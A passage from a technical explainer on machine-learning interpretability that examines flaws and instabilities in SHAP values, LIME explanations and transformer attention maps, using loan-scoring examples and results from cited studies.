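The averages are 0 for x₁ and +0.25 for x₂. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to x₂, which cannot change the output, and none to x₁, which determines it. A second tree, also from Létoffé and colleagues, has three features. The feature that determines the output again gets 0, while another gets −0.5 even though changing it, alone or together with the third feature, cannot change the output.

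Létoffé and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw in the payoff that SHAP divides. They define an explanation as a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output, which here is x₁ alone. They want to keep the Shapley formula but base the payoff on this kind of guarantee. For example, if the payoff were 1 for any set of features that guarantees the output and 0 for any other set, x₁ would get 1 and x₂ would get 0.

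A defender of SHAP can reply that it is meant to explain the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, as Aas and colleagues describe Shapley values, and not to test which features guarantee an output. Here that difference is 0.25. Knowing x₁ brings the expected output to 1, either up from 0.75 or down from 1.25, and the two changes cancel. Janzing and colleagues use similar reasoning against another objection to SHAP, arguing that if a feature has exactly its average value, it makes sense to say it contributes nothing to the output's departure from the average. The tree is a harder case because x₁ is not at its average, and its SHAP value is zero only because the two changes cancel.

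The reply is right about what SHAP measures. In this tree, as in the example where SHAP ranked A₃ highest although removing it didn't change the decision, the arithmetic is correct, but SHAP measures something other than what the reader wants to know. Many readers take a zero to mean that the model ignored the feature, and a waterfall plot contains nothing to correct them. A zero can mean that the feature never changes the score, or that it raises the score in some combinations and lowers it in others. Changing the feature and running the model again often shows which. In this tree, changing x₁ from 1 to 0 moves the output from 1 to 1.5.

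### Different answers from repeated runs

The values so far have been exact, but when the software samples background rows or coalitions, running it again on the same applicant can give different values. Hwang and colleagues call this explanation multiplicity. They measured it on four datasets and five types of model, using 100 background rows and repeating each explanation with five random seeds. They then compared all ten pairs of runs and counted how often the two runs in a pair disagreed.

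The table shows their results for KernelSHAP with an FT-Transformer, a type of neural network designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | People | Features | Pairs with a different top feature | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature was nearly always the same. On Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict serious payment problems within two years, the top feature changed at least once in the five runs for 67.7% of people. On the fourth dataset, which covers income, the top three features differed in 24% of pairs.

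The SHAP values themselves barely changed. Measured by overall distance, almost no two sets of values differed by more than Hwang and colleagues' benchmark for random variation. But a small change can reorder features whose values are close. If debt has a value of +8.6 points in one run and missed payments +8.4, a shift of 0.2 points in each could swap them. The swap hardly matters to someone who can see the size of the bars on a chart, but it matters a lot if a bank sends applicants only a ranked list of reasons.

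A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. For one German Credit applicant, the model gave a 94% probability of bad credit, yet no two of the five runs agreed on the top three features. Loan size ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and its SHAP value ranged from 0.018 to 0.088. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

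When Hwang and colleagues used K-Means clustering to condense the background into cluster averages, repeated runs agreed with each other much more closely, but their results often differed from SHAP values calculated from the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those in the full calculation in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, but in only 6% with ordinary random samples. Choosing the method with the closest agreement between runs would have meant choosing the less accurate one here.

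On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. Conditional SHAP produced less disagreement than interventional SHAP on the Diabetes data but didn't eliminate it. The top feature differed in 5.2% of pairs for one neural network and 5.8% for another, compared with 7.1% and 9.0% for interventional SHAP.

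Hwang and colleagues caution that their seed setting did not fix which coalitions KernelSHAP chose when it had to sample them, so they don't attribute all the variation to the background rows. This matters most for German Credit, where 16 features form 65,536 coalitions and the software used at most 1,024. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, which form 1,024 coalitions. KernelSHAP could include all of them, so the choice of background rows is the most likely cause of the 42.9%.

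### Using SHAP to advise an applicant

Even with a very simple model, SHAP values can mislead a refused applicant, who will naturally read them as a list of things to change. Suppose each extra $1,000 of debt adds one percentage point to the predicted risk, and the average applicant owes $9,000. Someone who owes $5,000 has a SHAP value of −4 points for debt, and someone who owes $9,000 has a value of 0. Both would lower their predicted risk by one point for every $1,000 they repaid, but neither could tell this from their SHAP value.

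Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, explain that SHAP estimates "situational importance", the consequence of a feature differing from its average. In a linear model with interventional filling-in, the value is

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's weight, or the change in the score for each extra unit. Dividing the SHAP value by the applicant's distance from the average recovers the weight, except when that distance is zero.

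The formula also explains why SHAP did so well in the LendingClub test. The model was linear in log-odds, and Chen and colleagues changed each feature to its average. The interventional value is exactly the change in log-odds that this produces. The test is good evidence for choosing interventional over conditional values with that kind of model, but it doesn't show that SHAP can predict the effect of a smaller change or that it works as well with a more flexible model.

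#### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models, SHAP values alone may be no better than guessing for this purpose. An example with one feature shows why. Two models give the same score to an applicant who owes $20,000, and the same score to the single reference person, who owes $5,000.

| Debt | Model A | Model B |
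|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (reference person) | 10% | 10% |
| $15,000 | 25% | 35% |
| $20,000 (applicant) | 30% | 30% |
| $25,000 | 35% | 25% |

When a model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the reference score, which is +20 points for both models. But if the applicant pays off $5,000, the risk falls to 25% under model A and rises to 35% under model B. The SHAP value doesn't show which will happen, because it depends only on the applicant's score and the score of someone who owes $5,000, not on the scores in between.

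The theorem generalises this. Someone sees only the attributions and has to decide between two descriptions of how the score behaves near the applicant's current value, such as "rising with debt" and "falling with debt". Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing the second when that one is true, each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

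specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both measures, and always choosing the same answer achieves 1 on one and 0 on the other. No rule based only on the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off.

The result covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, one of the four Shapley properties. Linear means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also has two conditions:

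- The feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and some of the background data must lie outside the small range in question. Income and debt fit this description, but a yes-or-no feature doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof could be extended to features with more than a few separate values.
- The type of model must be flexible enough to combine any of the behaviours in question near the applicant with a wide choice of behaviours elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models cannot.

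The proof works like the debt example. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both, because its scores far from the applicant can be adjusted to produce that attribution. A bank can rule out model B by building its model so that extra debt never lowers the predicted risk. The bank can then be certain of the direction of the effect, but because of the constraint, not the SHAP values.

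The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP might do better on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained 20 examples per network. One task was to infer from the attributions whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10% of its range, would increase the output. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but there was no way to know in advance when they would work.

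These changes were fairly small. SHAP compares the applicant with the background data, so it may be more informative about the effect of moving a feature all the way to a typical value, as it was for LendingClub. But few refused applicants can do that for every feature, and someone who can pay off only part of a debt needs to know what effect that would have.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. The bank can enter the application with $5,000 less debt and see the new score. Checking whether a feature matters anywhere within a range takes more queries, but the number may still be manageable. In one of their examples, which assumes a limit on how sharply the output can change, roughly 20,000 queries are enough to check ten features with no false alarms and more than 90% sensitivity. With its default setting, KernelSHAP would need about ten times as many model evaluations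 to explain one applicant's score using 30 features and 100 background rows.

#### Changes in the model and changes in the world

Even a direct query shows only how the model would score a changed application, not what would happen if the applicant tried to make that change in real life, because changing one fact may affect others. Someone who pays off a loan by putting off other bills would have less debt but more missed payments. Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for interventional SHAP covers only the program's inputs and output and leaves open how the real facts affect one another.

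*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) presents a method meant to include those real-world effects. The method divides a feature's total effect on the prediction into a direct part and an indirect part that works through other features. If lower debt made missed payments less likely, some of the benefit of paying off debt would appear as an indirect effect. The method requires knowing which features influence which, but Cickovic and Serafino point out that most machine-learning projects don't have a reliable causal graph.

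SHAP values explain a model's predictions, so a large value doesn't show that a feature causes people to default. Ragodos and colleagues found 150 business research papers that had used SHAP or LIME, and 42% of them drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model. Some claimed, for example, that a feature had a positive effect on the outcome because its attribution was positive. Ragodos and colleagues simulated data with a known linear relationship and found that the explanations often had the wrong sign, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. They advise researchers to use SHAP to suggest hypotheses about the world and then test those hypotheses by other means.

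## Fitting and checking a LIME explanation

SHAP values compare an applicant with the background data, so they may reveal little about how the model treats people only slightly different from that applicant. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to describe the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood around the applicant. The result depends heavily on the size of that neighbourhood, which the user chooses or leaves at its default.

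### The procedure

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a document. A row of 1s, one per part, stands for the original input.
2. Make altered copies by switching some parts off, which turns their 1s into 0s. Ribeiro and colleagues pick at random how many parts to keep, then which ones.
3. Run the complex model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
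5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the recorded outputs. Copies with larger weights count for more.
6. Report the coefficients of the simple model.

The formal objective is

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The symbols mean:

- x is the input, and ξ(x) (xi) is its explanation.
- f is the complex model, g is a candidate surrogate, and G is the family of simple models to choose from.
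- πₓ (pi) is the weight given to each copy for its closeness to x.
- L is the surrogate's error in reproducing f's outputs near x.
- Ω (omega) is a penalty for complexity.

For a linear surrogate, the error and the weights are

L = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its row of 1s and 0s, D is its distance from the original, and σ (sigma) is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02.

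Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for a surrogate that uses at most K parts and to infinity for one that uses more. Trying every set of K parts would take too long, so they select the parts with Lasso and then refit the weights by least squares.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tests whether LIME finds the words a classifier actually uses. The test used classifiers trained on product reviews and limited to at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME selects the right words for fairly simple models, but the test didn't check the weights LIME gave them.

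### Text, images and tables

For text, the parts are usually words, but they could also be the five passages in the assistant's prompt. LIME switches one off by removing it. For images, the parts are superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), and LIME switches one off by painting it grey.

The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The colour covers the whole picture, so no set of patches can explain the label.

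LIME works better when the model relies on something in one area of the picture. In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training pictures had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 new pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

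Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course first saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Two were wrong, one for a husky on snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted the patches that had contributed to each prediction.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
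| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Still, the explanations pointed to a fault the researchers knew was there, and nearly all the students noticed it.

Tabular data needs an extra step because a number such as income has no obvious "off" position. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default method. The software splits each feature's values into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the training data. To make an altered applicant, it picks a range at random for each feature and draws a value from it. The feature is coded as 1 if that value falls in the real applicant's range and 0 otherwise.

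The coefficient for debt therefore compares the applicant's range with all the other ranges, both higher and lower. Suppose predicted risk rises steadily with debt and averages 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% in the four ranges. For someone in the third range, the coefficient is 20 minus the average of the other three, or +3.3 points. For someone in the second, it is −3.3. Both applicants would lower their predicted risk by paying off debt, but debt appears to raise risk in one explanation and lower it in the other. If there were only three ranges, averaging 10%, 15% and 20%, the coefficient for someone in the middle range would be zero.

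Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that, apart from sampling noise, the explanation depends only on which ranges the applicant's values fall into. Two people in the same ranges get the same explanation even if the bank approves one and refuses the other. Someone whose income is just over a boundary can get a completely different explanation from someone just under it.

The LIME software samples each feature independently, so it can create the same kinds of impossible applicant as interventional SHAP. Correlated features also worsened LIME's rankings in the Bank of England staff's simulation.

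### How wide is "local"?

The effect of kernel width is easiest to see with a single feature that isn't split into ranges. Suppose a model returns 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", and the applicant earns $42,000. We run the model at five incomes and fit a line to the outputs, first with equal weights and then with weights exp(−d²/25), where d is the distance from $42,000 in thousands of dollars. The second set of weights corresponds to a kernel width of $5,000.

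| Income ($1,000s) | Model's output | Equal weights | Weights exp(−d²/25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 37 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 42 (applicant) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 47 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 52 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| **Fitted slope per $1,000** | | **−0.02** | **+0.075** |

The incomes are evenly spaced around the applicant's, so the slope is the sum of weight × d × output divided by the sum of weight × d². With equal weights, that is (−10 + 5) / 250 = −0.02. With the narrower weights, it is (−0.18 + 1.84) / 22.06, or about +0.075.

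The first line implies that a higher income counts against approval, and the second implies that it counts in favour. Both are calculated correctly. They differ because the equal weights give the approval at $32,000 and the refusal at $52,000 full influence, while the narrower weights give them almost none. The slope changes sign at a width of about $10,400, where income has a coefficient of zero.

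This model is unusually erratic, and the width matters less when a model's output changes smoothly. But LIME's default width for tables is large: *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as three-quarters of the square root of the number of features. At that width, an altered applicant who falls into a different range on every feature still gets 41% of the weight of one who matches on all of them. The default settings may therefore not show what happens close to the applicant.

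Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on artificial data. They divided the data into six regions and made the correct label in each depend on a different set of three of the eight features. After training a random forest, they ran LIME 100 times on one point per region and recorded its top three features each time. In several regions, LIME mostly chose the features that separated the regions instead of those that determined the label within them. When they reduced LIME's sampling range to a tenth of the default for one of these points, it identified the three local features.

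### Other settings and the quality of the fit

**Number of samples.** More samples reduce random variation but require more runs of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes to explain each prediction of an image network. *GLIME* (2023) proves that a large enough sample brings LIME's coefficients close to the values they would reach with unlimited samples, but the sample size this proof requires grows more than sixteenfold with each added part of the input. This is a worst-case bound, and many fewer samples may be enough in practice.

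**Size of segments.** A large superpixel can combine an animal with the snow behind it. Smaller superpixels can separate the two, but they leave more coefficients to estimate, and greying out a single superpixel may barely change the output. Size also affects the coefficients directly. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, a superpixel's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which measure how the output responds as the image changes gradually from a reference image to the real one.

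A shorter list of features makes a LIME explanation easier to read, but the cut-off can keep one feature and drop another that is almost as important. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using Lasso to select the top five features, and got different selections. It argues that Lasso adds to the instability caused by random sampling.

**Regularisation.** LIME's default for tables is ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the default penalty of 1 has almost no effect with 5,000 samples and a reasonably wide kernel, whereas a penalty of 1,000 shrinks the coefficients visibly. A very narrow kernel makes most of the sample weights tiny, so even a small penalty can matter.

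Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating how faithful the surrogate is and showing the user that estimate. One measure is a weighted R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, with nearby samples counting most. In the income example, it is 0.08 with equal weights and 0.41 with the narrower ones. A second check is to compare the surrogate's prediction for the applicant with the model's output, which is 1. The first line predicts 0.60 and the second 0.78. A reader could see from these numbers that neither slope describes the model well.

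R² measures fit only on the samples LIME generated, using the weights it gave them, so a high value isn't enough to confirm the explanation. Other people also need the settings to reproduce it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends reporting the kernel width, segmentation method and sampling parameters. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of lung cancer classifiers, reports using 1,000 samples and Quickshift, a standard segmentation method. It also used the same segments for all three models it compared, so differences between their explanations could not come from how LIME divided the image.

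### Repeated runs and nearby inputs

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise". In later tests, its robustness depended on the model, the input and the settings.

Zhang and colleagues got very consistent results from LIME in some cases. With a classifier that sorted posts into electronics and cryptography, LIME selected the same three relevant words for one post in each of 100 runs. For another post, the words it selected were uninformative. They also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. It consistently selected the same five features, including race and age, and Zhang and colleagues judged these explanations trustworthy. But their tests on artificial data show that LIME can repeatedly select features that matter little near the input.

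Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, developed two measures that a bank could use:

- The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average overlap between the features selected in two runs. If two runs each list seven features and share five, they score 71%.
- The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) takes each selected feature and calculates how often its 95% confidence intervals from two runs overlap, then averages the results over the features.

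They tested the measures on a gradient-boosted tree model trained with 20 features from Italian loan records. The full dataset had 56,311 records, 3% of them for bad payers. For one customer correctly classified as a good payer, they ran LIME ten times with each of two groups of settings. One group gave consistent explanations, led by the customer's credit bureau score and the absence of unpaid instalments in the past year. The other, which had a poorly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty, gave a different explanation on each run. Calculating both measures took less than 12 seconds on a laptop, so a bank has little reason to rely on a single run.

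The CSI needs some care, because wide confidence intervals overlap easily and very uncertain coefficients can therefore score well.

Comparing the explanations for two nearly identical inputs is a harder test. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched near each input for the point that gave the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. In a simple two-feature example, LIME and SHAP were both stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably for a small neural network. Adding slight noise to images of handwritten digits hardly changed the network's confidence but sometimes greatly changed LIME's explanation.

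Some of this variation may be LIME's own sampling noise, which dividing by a very small distance magnifies.

LIME can be less stable than other methods and still be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on models simple enough that the correct explanations were known. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three, but its explanations were the closest to the correct ones.

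### When coefficients follow the gradient and when they vanish

With enough samples, LIME's coefficients settle at values that mathematicians can sometimes calculate exactly. Garreau and von Luxburg did this for linear models in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), using a slightly simplified version of tabular LIME. They found that each coefficient is proportional to the model's gradient for that feature, or how fast the output changes as the feature increases. Features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

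However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. In one experiment, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect. x₁ and x₂ were equally influential, but with a kernel width of 1, LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore advise against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients.

Reducing the kernel width to 0.53 made the second coefficient vanish but not the first. The constant for x₂ depends on the kernel width and on where the input lies within its range, and at this width it was zero. The estimates for x₂ were converging to zero, so more samples would not have recovered its effect, and repeated runs would have consistently shown no effect for an important feature.

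There is a proof that the surrogate generally has some error at the input it is meant to explain, even when the model is linear. Replacing exact values with ranges loses information that a larger sample cannot restore.

Their follow-up paper covers the default software and more kinds of model. They again find that LIME ignores features the model doesn't use and gives sensible results for linear models. But it can produce misleading artefacts for decision trees and other models that divide the input space into blocks. This matters for credit scoring, where such models are common.

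### What the proposed repairs fix

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 50 variants of LIME and sorts the method's problems into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Most variants change how LIME generates samples or how it fits the surrogate. The table gives some examples and their main drawbacks.

| Variant | What it changes | Problem it addresses | Cost |
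|---|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | Sets the number of samples adaptively | Different features on repeated runs | More runs of the model, with no fixed limit known beforehand |
| BayLIME | Can combine the samples with prior information about the weights | Unstable coefficients, poor fit | A bad prior can make the result stable but wrong |
| DLIME | Uses nearby training records instead of random samples | Random variation | Needs training data and may fit poorly where records are sparse |
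| OptiLIME | Chooses the kernel width automatically | Trade-off between stability and fit | The chosen width may not suit the reader's question |
| MeLIME | Samples with a generator fitted to real data | Unrealistic samples | A second model to train and check |
| QLIME | Fits a curved surrogate | Poor linear fit | Harder to read than one weight per feature |

There is often a trade-off between stability and locality. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyses a version of LIME for continuous features and proves a limit on how fast its explanation can change between neighbouring inputs. The limit doubles when the spread of the samples halves. Sampling more widely can therefore make the explanation more stable, but it then describes a larger area.

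There is less evidence for any one LIME variant than the number of papers suggests. Knab and colleagues found that about half the methods had no public code and that many papers compared their method only with standard LIME. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* did compare its non-linear method, HF-LIME, with both standard LIME and another variant, and found that HF-LIME fit three types of classifier with lower error. But the comparison used the default width, so it doesn't show that this width is the right one.

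Users can check and stabilize a LIME explanation without a new variant of the method. If the input is split into ten words or passages, there are only 1,024 on-off combinations, so a user can run them all and eliminate sampling noise. With more parts, the user can increase the sample size until repeated runs agree. In both cases, repeating the fit at several kernel widths shows whether the conclusion depends on the width. Fixing the random seed also makes repeated runs match, but it hides the sampling variation without reducing it.

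### From LIME to KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP differ mainly in their weights, so we can compare them on the loan applicant's eight combinations of features without sampling. Each feature takes either the applicant's value or the typical one, and the coefficients are in percentage points of risk.

| Weights | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default width | +3.3 | +7.2 | +10.0 | +20.5 |
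| LIME, very narrow (each changed feature cuts the weight a hundredfold) | +3.0 | +6.0 | +8.1 | +17.1 |
| KernelSHAP | +3 | +7 | +10 | +20 |

The very narrow fit gives nearly the same results as replacing one feature at a time, which lowers the applicant's score by 3, 6 or 8 points, depending on the feature. LIME's coefficients, unlike KernelSHAP's values, don't have to add up to the full 20-point gap. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that this makes it harder to check whether the coefficients account for the whole prediction.

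LIME gives the most weight to combinations close to the applicant. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) notes. With three features, KernelSHAP gives equal weight to combinations that keep one or two of the applicant's values. Lundberg and Lee's proof that the regression returns Shapley values also requires squared error and no complexity penalty, whereas LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb.

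KernelSHAP removes the need to choose a kernel width and guarantees that the feature values add up to the correct total. However, it loses LIME's focus on the area around the applicant, and the exact result may assign a value to every feature instead of a short list. KernelSHAP suits a bank that wants to divide up the full difference between two scores. A narrow LIME fit is closer to what an applicant needs when asking about small changes, although running the model on each proposed change shows its effect directly.

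## Reading attention maps

SHAP and LIME alter a model's input and measure how its output changes. An attention map displays weights that a transformer calculated while producing its output, so it needs no altered inputs. Since 2019, researchers have been testing whether those weights show which inputs mattered.

### The attention formula

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates all the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned settings. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of one head at position i as a weighted sum:

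yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × f(xⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The symbols mean:

- xⱼ is the vector at position j as it enters the layer.
- qᵢ is the query, which the head calculates from the position it is updating.
- kⱼ is the key, which it calculates from each position it can draw on. The product qᵢ · kⱼ is a score for how well the two match, and d is the number of entries in each.
- αᵢⱼ (alpha) is the attention weight. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.
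- f(xⱼ) is the transformed value vector. The head calculates a value from xⱼ and multiplies it by an output matrix. This is the content that position j supplies.

If three positions have scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 after the division by √d, their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

When a model generates text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The layer adds the heads' outputs to each position's existing vector through a residual connection. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

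### From weights to a heat map

A heat map shades each token by its attention weight. To explain why the assistant wrote "1889", a developer might shade the five passages according to the weights at the position where the model produced that date. The developer first has to choose a layer and a head. BERT-base, an early language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 sets of weights. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads has 1,152.

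Different attention heads in the same model can highlight different parts of the same text. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, a football match report and asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances that the answer mentions. Heads in layers 6 and 25 gave high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

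The developer also has to choose which position to read the weights from. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues looked at the step that takes in "a" and produces "student". Heads in the earlier layers put their weight on "ein" ("a"), while heads in the later layers put it on "Schüler" ("student"). Matching German and English words by the step's input instead of its output cut the error rate in the best layer from 47.7% to 29.8%.

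The colours also depend on how the software scales the weights. If it divides each head's weights by that head's highest weight, a head that peaks at 0.02 looks as bright as one that peaks at 0.9.

#### Combining layers with attention rollout

Many maps avoid choosing a head by averaging all the heads in a layer. Combining layers is harder, because information can reach a position through an intermediate one. Suppose a tiny two-layer model has three positions: the date in passage 2, the full stop after it, and the position that produces the answer. The weights, rounded, are:

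| Layer | Position being updated | Weight on the date | Weight on the full stop | Weight on the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full stop | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| 1 | Answer position | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Answer position | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A map of layer 2 highlights the full stop and leaves the date blank, but attention in layer 1 had already copied information from the date to the full stop's position.

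Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace such paths. Rollout first accounts for the residual connection by halving every weight and adding 0.5 to each position's weight on itself. It then multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products, as set out in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022). After this adjustment, the answer position has a weight of 0.45 on the full stop in layer 2, and the full stop has a weight of 0.4 on the date in layer 1. The date's share is therefore 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. The full stop's share is 0.27 and the answer position's is 0.55.

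Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the predicted probability of the correct answer. They compared the ranking of words by this change with the ranking by attention. The rank correlation for raw attention was 0.69 in the first layer, where each position still mostly represented its own word, but −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. For rollout, it rose steadily to 0.71 in the last layer.

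Rollout improved on raw attention much less in a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. Its final-layer correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout also uses only the attention weights, so it gives the same map for why the model favoured "singular" as for why it gave "plural" any probability. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds gradients to produce a separate map for each possible output.

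### Why a large weight can mean a small contribution

The formula multiplies each weight by a vector, and a heat map shows only the weight. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a long vector with a small weight can contribute more than a short vector with a large one. Suppose a head draws on three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed value vector | Length of contribution |
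|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Token A is the brightest on the map but contributes the least. Token B contributes almost six times as much with less than a third of Token A's attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues observed this in BERT when they ran it on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The marker that separates the two paragraphs got very large weights in many heads, as earlier researchers had noticed, but its value vectors were short. Across heads and texts, the correlation between the marker's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Commas and full stops showed the same pattern more weakly. In the translation model, ranking words by the length of their contribution instead of their weight reduced the best layer's error rate further, from 29.8% to 25.0%.

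A vector's length doesn't show its direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, so both would look important even though they have little joint effect. *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines the attention weight with the vector's relative length and its direction. It tested this measure on language models by removing the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. At every removal rate tested, contribution weights identified important tokens more reliably than raw attention or two measures based on attention and value vectors.

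### The 2019 dispute

Most of the early evidence on whether attention explains a model's predictions comes from models simpler than transformers. In these models, an encoder turned each word into a vector, a single attention layer averaged those vectors, and an output layer made the prediction. The encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector for each word could carry information about all the others.

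#### The case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the output. They tested this on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

"Attention is not Explanation" measured the rank correlation between attention and gradients. With BiLSTM encoders, the average ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. The correlation between attention and the effect of deleting each word was similarly low. With an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

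They then altered the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the word "waste" stood out on the attention map. Shuffling the weights at random changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for and found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. For patients with the diagnosis, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes strongly indicated diabetes.

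Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower bar. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer correctly, ignoring what the encoder had done to them. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the model's decision changed. For a model that sorts questions into ten topics, the results were:

| What changed the decision | Share of texts |
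|---|---|
| Removing the largest weight, but not a random one | 8.7% |
| Removing a random weight, but not the largest | 1.3% |
| Removing either | 0.5% |
| Neither | 89.6% |

The largest weight therefore mattered more often than a random one, but usually neither was decisive. One reason is that several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic.

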